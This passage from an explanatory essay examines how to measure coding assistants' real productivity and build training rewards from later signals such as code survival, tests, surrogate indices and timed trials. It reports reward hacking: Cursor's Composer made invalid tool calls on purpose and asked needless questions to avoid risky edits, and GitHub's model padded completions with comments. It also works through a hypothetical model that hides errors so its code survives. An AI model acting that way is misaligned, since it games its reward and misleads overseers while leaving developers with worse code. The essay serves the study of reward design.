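| Time to completion | Measure from the first request to the finished task | Tasks differ in difficulty, and developers do other work while an agent runs | Do less than the task requires, or declare it finished early |

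A pull request often combines code from several responses with the developer's own edits. If 12 responses contributed and the company credits them all when a colleague merges the pull request, it also rewards the one that led the developer to spend an hour on an approach that failed. Over enough pull requests, helpful responses will appear more often in the successful ones, so training can still work, but it needs more data.

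Tracking individual lines is more precise, but it misses responses that leave no lines behind, such as a question that prevents a day of wasted work. It also misses faults of omission. The date patch might lack a check for unreadable dates, for example, and there would be no line to trace that fault to.

Rewarding code for surviving can even favor abandoned projects over successful ones. If a student gives up on an app after a weekend, all of the assistant's code stays in place for years, whereas a successful start-up may rewrite the same code within a month because its customers want more. The company could reduce this problem by comparing responses within the same project, or by counting only files that people later edited.

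Review time is just as ambiguous. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, which could mean that the code was worse or only that it was harder to follow. A short review could mean that the code was clear or that the reviewer was tired.

Time to completion is the closest measure of realized productivity, but only when the tasks being compared are similar. Some developers in METR's late-2025 trial said they attempted different types of task when they had agents. Their average time per task could therefore change even if agents didn't speed up any task.

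### What GitHub and Cursor measure

A company that rewards surviving code has to choose between measuring the number of lines that survive and the share that survive. If one response solves a problem in 100 lines and 60 survive, while another solves it in 30 lines that all survive, the first scores higher by number and the second by share. But a response that changes one safe line and leaves most of the problem unsolved also scores well by share.

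According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It added other goals, including accepted and retained characters, which count only text that developers accept and then keep.

A newer model scored 20% higher on that measure and 12% higher on acceptance rate. Assuming both models showed the same number of suggestions, developers kept about 7% more characters from each accepted suggestion. The newer model also had 35% lower latency, which may explain some of the improvement.

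While training the model, GitHub found that an early version wrote overly long completions full of comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, which means earning a higher reward without doing the intended job better, and responded by penalizing unnecessary comments. It doesn't say whether the reward counted retained characters. A reward that did could be hacked in the same way, because a harmless comment is easy to accept and people seldom delete one.

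Cursor's two cases of reward hacking needed different fixes. Composer was making invalid tool calls on purpose, and the company stopped this by counting those calls as failures. The needless questions were harder to fix, because the reward favored avoiding risky edits no matter how rarely the model was already editing.

Jackson and colleagues say that each attempt at reward hacking in effect becomes a bug report for the training system. That is true of tricks that show up in a chart, as the drop in Composer's editing did. If Composer learned to hide errors, more of its edits might persist and fewer users might complain, so Cursor's published charts would show an improvement.

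Cursor expects its feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users will return every few hours and judge a complete result, and Jackson and colleagues think these judgments will be rarer but clearer. The judgments should also reflect more of the work's consequences. However, each one will cover many more of the model's decisions, so it will be harder to tell which of them made the result good or bad.

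Waiting weeks for a signal creates another problem for this kind of training. Cursor wants data from the current version of the model, because training on older data is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. At its fastest reported pace of one new version every five hours, Cursor would release 144 versions in the 30 days it took to learn whether an edit had survived. It could avoid this wait by training a reward model to predict the 30-day result from the data available within an hour.

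### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Test results are among the best early evidence, but they leave out much of what reviewers look for. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

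The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across five models, the test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainer-based scores.

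Some of the rejected code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke something elsewhere in the project or didn't properly fix the bug, so the tests had missed functional errors as well as style problems. METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a change included its own tests, which made the review more lenient.

The models may have been capable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current agents. METR found some evidence that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' approval, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

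The low approval rate for human code matters almost as much for training. The projects had already merged those changes, yet the reviewers rejected about a third of them. A merge is therefore a noisy label for a single response, even when an expert reviewer reads the code carefully.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests may check for one specific change and so fail other valid solutions. METR's maintainers found this problem in only one of the 27 issues they checked for it. When it does happen, training on the tests rewards a model for guessing the original author's solution.

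### Predicting slow outcomes from early signals

Economists have a similar problem when they study job training, because its full effect on people's careers takes years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a prediction of the late one:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the slow outcome, which for a coding assistant could be the total hours people spend on a task, including six months of repairs. S is the set of early signals, such as test results, review comments and whether the code is still in place after a week. X covers facts that the assistant can't affect, such as the developer's experience and the age of the project. The index is the average Y for past tasks with the same S and X.

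The company needs two sets of data to use the index. The first is older records that contain both the early signals and the eventual hours, which show how the two are related. The second comes from a new experiment in which the company randomly assigns tasks to two models and records only the early signals. The company then calculates the index for every task, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated effect on Y.

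In the simplest version, the company multiplies a new model's effect on each signal by that signal's weight and adds the results. Suppose that in the older records, each extra round of review is associated with two more hours of work, and each extra ten percentage points of code lost in the first week with another half hour. A new model that cuts review by 0.3 rounds and lost code by four points would save an estimated 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 hours per task.

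The estimate is correct under three conditions:

1. The assignment of models in the experiment is random, or as good as random after accounting for X.
2. The model affects the outcome only through the early signals. Once they are known, knowing which model did the work doesn't help predict the hours. This is the surrogacy condition.
3. The same signals and background predict the same outcome in the older records and in the experiment.

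Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training program in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them from the first six quarters, using the relationship between early and late results at three other sites. The predictions came close to the measured effects over nine years. For average employment rates, the method also reduced the standard error by 35%.

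They recognize that the surrogacy condition is often doubtful. For example, smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings by improving skills that test scores don't measure. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) examines another weakness, which arises when something unrecorded affects both the early signals and the outcome. Careful developers may keep more of an assistant's code because they ask for better code, and have fewer bugs because they check it. An index fitted to their records would give the surviving code too much credit for the lack of bugs.

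### When the model trains on the index

A model trained on an index adapts to it, whereas job training programs don't adapt to the formula that economists use to evaluate them. Suppose a company's only early signal is whether a change survives its first month untouched. In its records, changes that survive take three hours in total on average, and the others take eight. The old model's changes survive 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5 hours.

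After training on the index, 80% of the changes survive, and the predicted average falls to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4 hours. But the additional changes survive only because the model has learned to hide errors. Each takes ten hours once someone discovers the missing records and repairs the damage. The true average is:

0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.4 hours

The index predicts that developers save an hour per task, but they actually lose 24 minutes. Surviving changes took three hours with the old model and take 4.75 hours with the new one, so even among surviving changes, knowing which model wrote the code helps predict the outcome. Training has therefore broken the surrogacy condition, even if it held before.

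The company couldn't discover this from the two datasets it used to build the index. Athey and colleagues note that surrogacy can't be tested unless the same data contain the treatment, the signals and the outcome, so the company would have to observe the slow outcome for the new model. It could then refit the index, but the next round of training might raise the new index in some other way.

An index can still be better than the raw early signals. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to target customers and compared its predictions with revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that directly maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing approach. But a language model that can write any program has far more ways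 to exploit an index than a rule for targeting customers does.

### Short and long experiments on online platforms

Online platforms have more experience with this problem than AI companies do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that changes which look good in a short experiment rarely prove harmful later. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

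The exceptions are worrying for coding assistants because some involve quality. Facebook weakened its ranking penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Bing deliberately gave some people less relevant search results. These people put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

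Code that is hard to maintain might have a similar effect, since it looks fine at first and causes extra work later. This is only an analogy, because nobody at the workshop presented evidence about code. But it suggests that a company should run its longest experiments on code.

The experts generally preferred indices learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary records. People who use a service heavily one week tend to use it heavily months later, often for reasons unrelated to changes in the product. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

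Learning an index from experiments requires many long-running experiments, which Sigerson and colleagues say few platforms have. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) develops a way to combine many past experiments that each provide only weak evidence. An AI company may run many experiments, but to learn about long-term effects it would have to leave some users on an old model for months while everyone else got better ones.

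### Two models, one task

The most direct check is to time people working with each model. METR did this in its November pilot and found a 1.8-fold speed-up with Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. Everyone worked on the same script, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best, as developers had in METR's earlier trial. METR counted only active human time, which matters when an agent can keep running while its user does something else.

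The online essay *We need to get serious about uplift studies* also recommends comparing people using one generation of AI with people using the next. The alternative is to rely on old records of unassisted work, which are becoming a poor match for the tasks people do now.

A company could audit a round of preference training in the same way, by comparing the model before and after it.

The pilot's task was unusually easy to score, because a script's running time is a single number. Success didn't depend on whether anyone could maintain the script a year later. The speed-up may also be quite different on other kinds of work. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is much larger than a company would expect after one round of training, and small differences take a lot of work to measure.

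### How many tasks a trial needs

A standard formula gives the number of tasks, n, that each model needs:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in average log time that the trial should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of log time between tasks. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

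Working times vary a lot. If σ is 1, a task one standard deviation above the average takes about 2.7 times as long as an average one. A 5% difference in time is about 0.05 in log time, so n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or about 6,300 tasks per model.

| Difference in time | Tasks per model if σ = 1 | Tasks per model if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 390 | 140 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 570 |
| 5% | 6,300 | 2,300 |
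| 1% | 157,000 | 57,000 |

The last column shows how much good forecasts can save. METR's early-2025 trial adjusted for how long developers expected each task to take, and its confidence interval implies that a standard deviation of about 0.6 remained. A company could ask for similar forecasts before assigning a model.

The trial needs more tasks if the company gives each developer one model throughout, because tasks by the same person tend to resemble each other and so provide less information. With 20 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many. Assigning a model separately for each task avoids most of this increase, but developers then have to keep switching models.

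Without forecasts, the 5% comparison takes about 12,600 tasks in total. At two hours each, that is roughly 25,000 hours of work, which would cost $1.3 million at the $50 an hour METR paid in its second trial, or $3.8 million at the $150 an hour it paid in its first.

Few researchers run trials close to this size. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* about studies that measure how AI affects human performance. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The experts also described models changing mid-study, so a company would have to keep both versions unchanged until the trial ended.

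Measuring later events can require even larger samples. If teams revert 2% of pull requests written with one model and 1.8% with another, a company needs about 73,000 pull requests per model to detect the difference by the same standards. But a company with access to its customers' project histories can count reverts automatically, whereas timing a task requires the developer's cooperation.

None of this can provide a label for every response. When two people each do one task with different models, chance differences in log time have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is 28 times the 0.05 difference the trial is designed to detect. A trial can show whether a training signal improves the model on average, but the signal itself has to come from a measure that is easier to collect.

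### Combining ratings, later events and trials

A company could use each source for what it measures best. Ratings would show how much people liked the help, later events would provide evidence of results, and occasional trials would check whether the events still predicted time saved. In its simplest form, the reward would be:

reward = a · liking + b · predicted results

A reward model trained on ratings would supply the liking score, and an index of tests, reviews, survival and reverts would supply the predicted results. Trials can help set b and the weights within the index, but they can't determine a, because the company and its customers have to decide how much extra time a more pleasant assistant is worth.

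Every few months, the company would randomly assign real tasks to a model from before the latest training and one from after it, then record the time people spent, including time spent on repairs. If the index had predicted a 10% saving but the trial measured 4%, the company would know that the newer model had raised the index by more than it had saved time. With 6,300 tasks per model and no forecasts, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. That is enough to reject the 10% prediction, but the true saving could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7.5%.

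One trial also can't show which signal caused the problem. To find out, the company could train several versions, weighting the signals differently in each, and see which signals rose without a matching gain in time saved. That multiplies the cost, so it would probably test only the signals it trusted least.

The company should also keep some measures out of the reward. Blind reviews by maintainers, like those METR organized, would be a good choice because they are too slow and expensive for routine training but can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update was not independent of the reward in this way.

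Privacy may be a greater obstacle than statistics. To follow a response for months, an AI company needs access to a customer's code, review comments and bug reports, and often to records of when people worked. In 2024 GitHub offered a limited test of Copilot models customized for individual companies. Customers could let GitHub collect developers' prompts and Copilot's suggestions for further training, but it would use the data only for that customer's own model (GitHub, 2024). Under such terms, data from one customer can't improve the model that everyone else uses.

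Customers could calculate the signals on their own computers and send back only a score for each response. This would keep the code private but make it harder for the AI company to investigate a suspicious rise in scores. The company could also use open-source projects, whose histories are public, though their code and working habits may differ from those inside a business.

Developers may object even if their employers agree, because a record of how long every task took and how often colleagues rejected the result could also be used to rank staff. People who feared this might avoid using the assistant for difficult work, and the data would make the assistant look better than it was.

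A large AI company may be able to afford a few million dollars for a trial, but the result might not apply to beginners, other programming languages or older codebases, each of which could need its own trial. By the time a three-month trial and months of follow-up ended, the company would probably have replaced both model versions, so the result would mainly be useful for correcting the reward for their successors.
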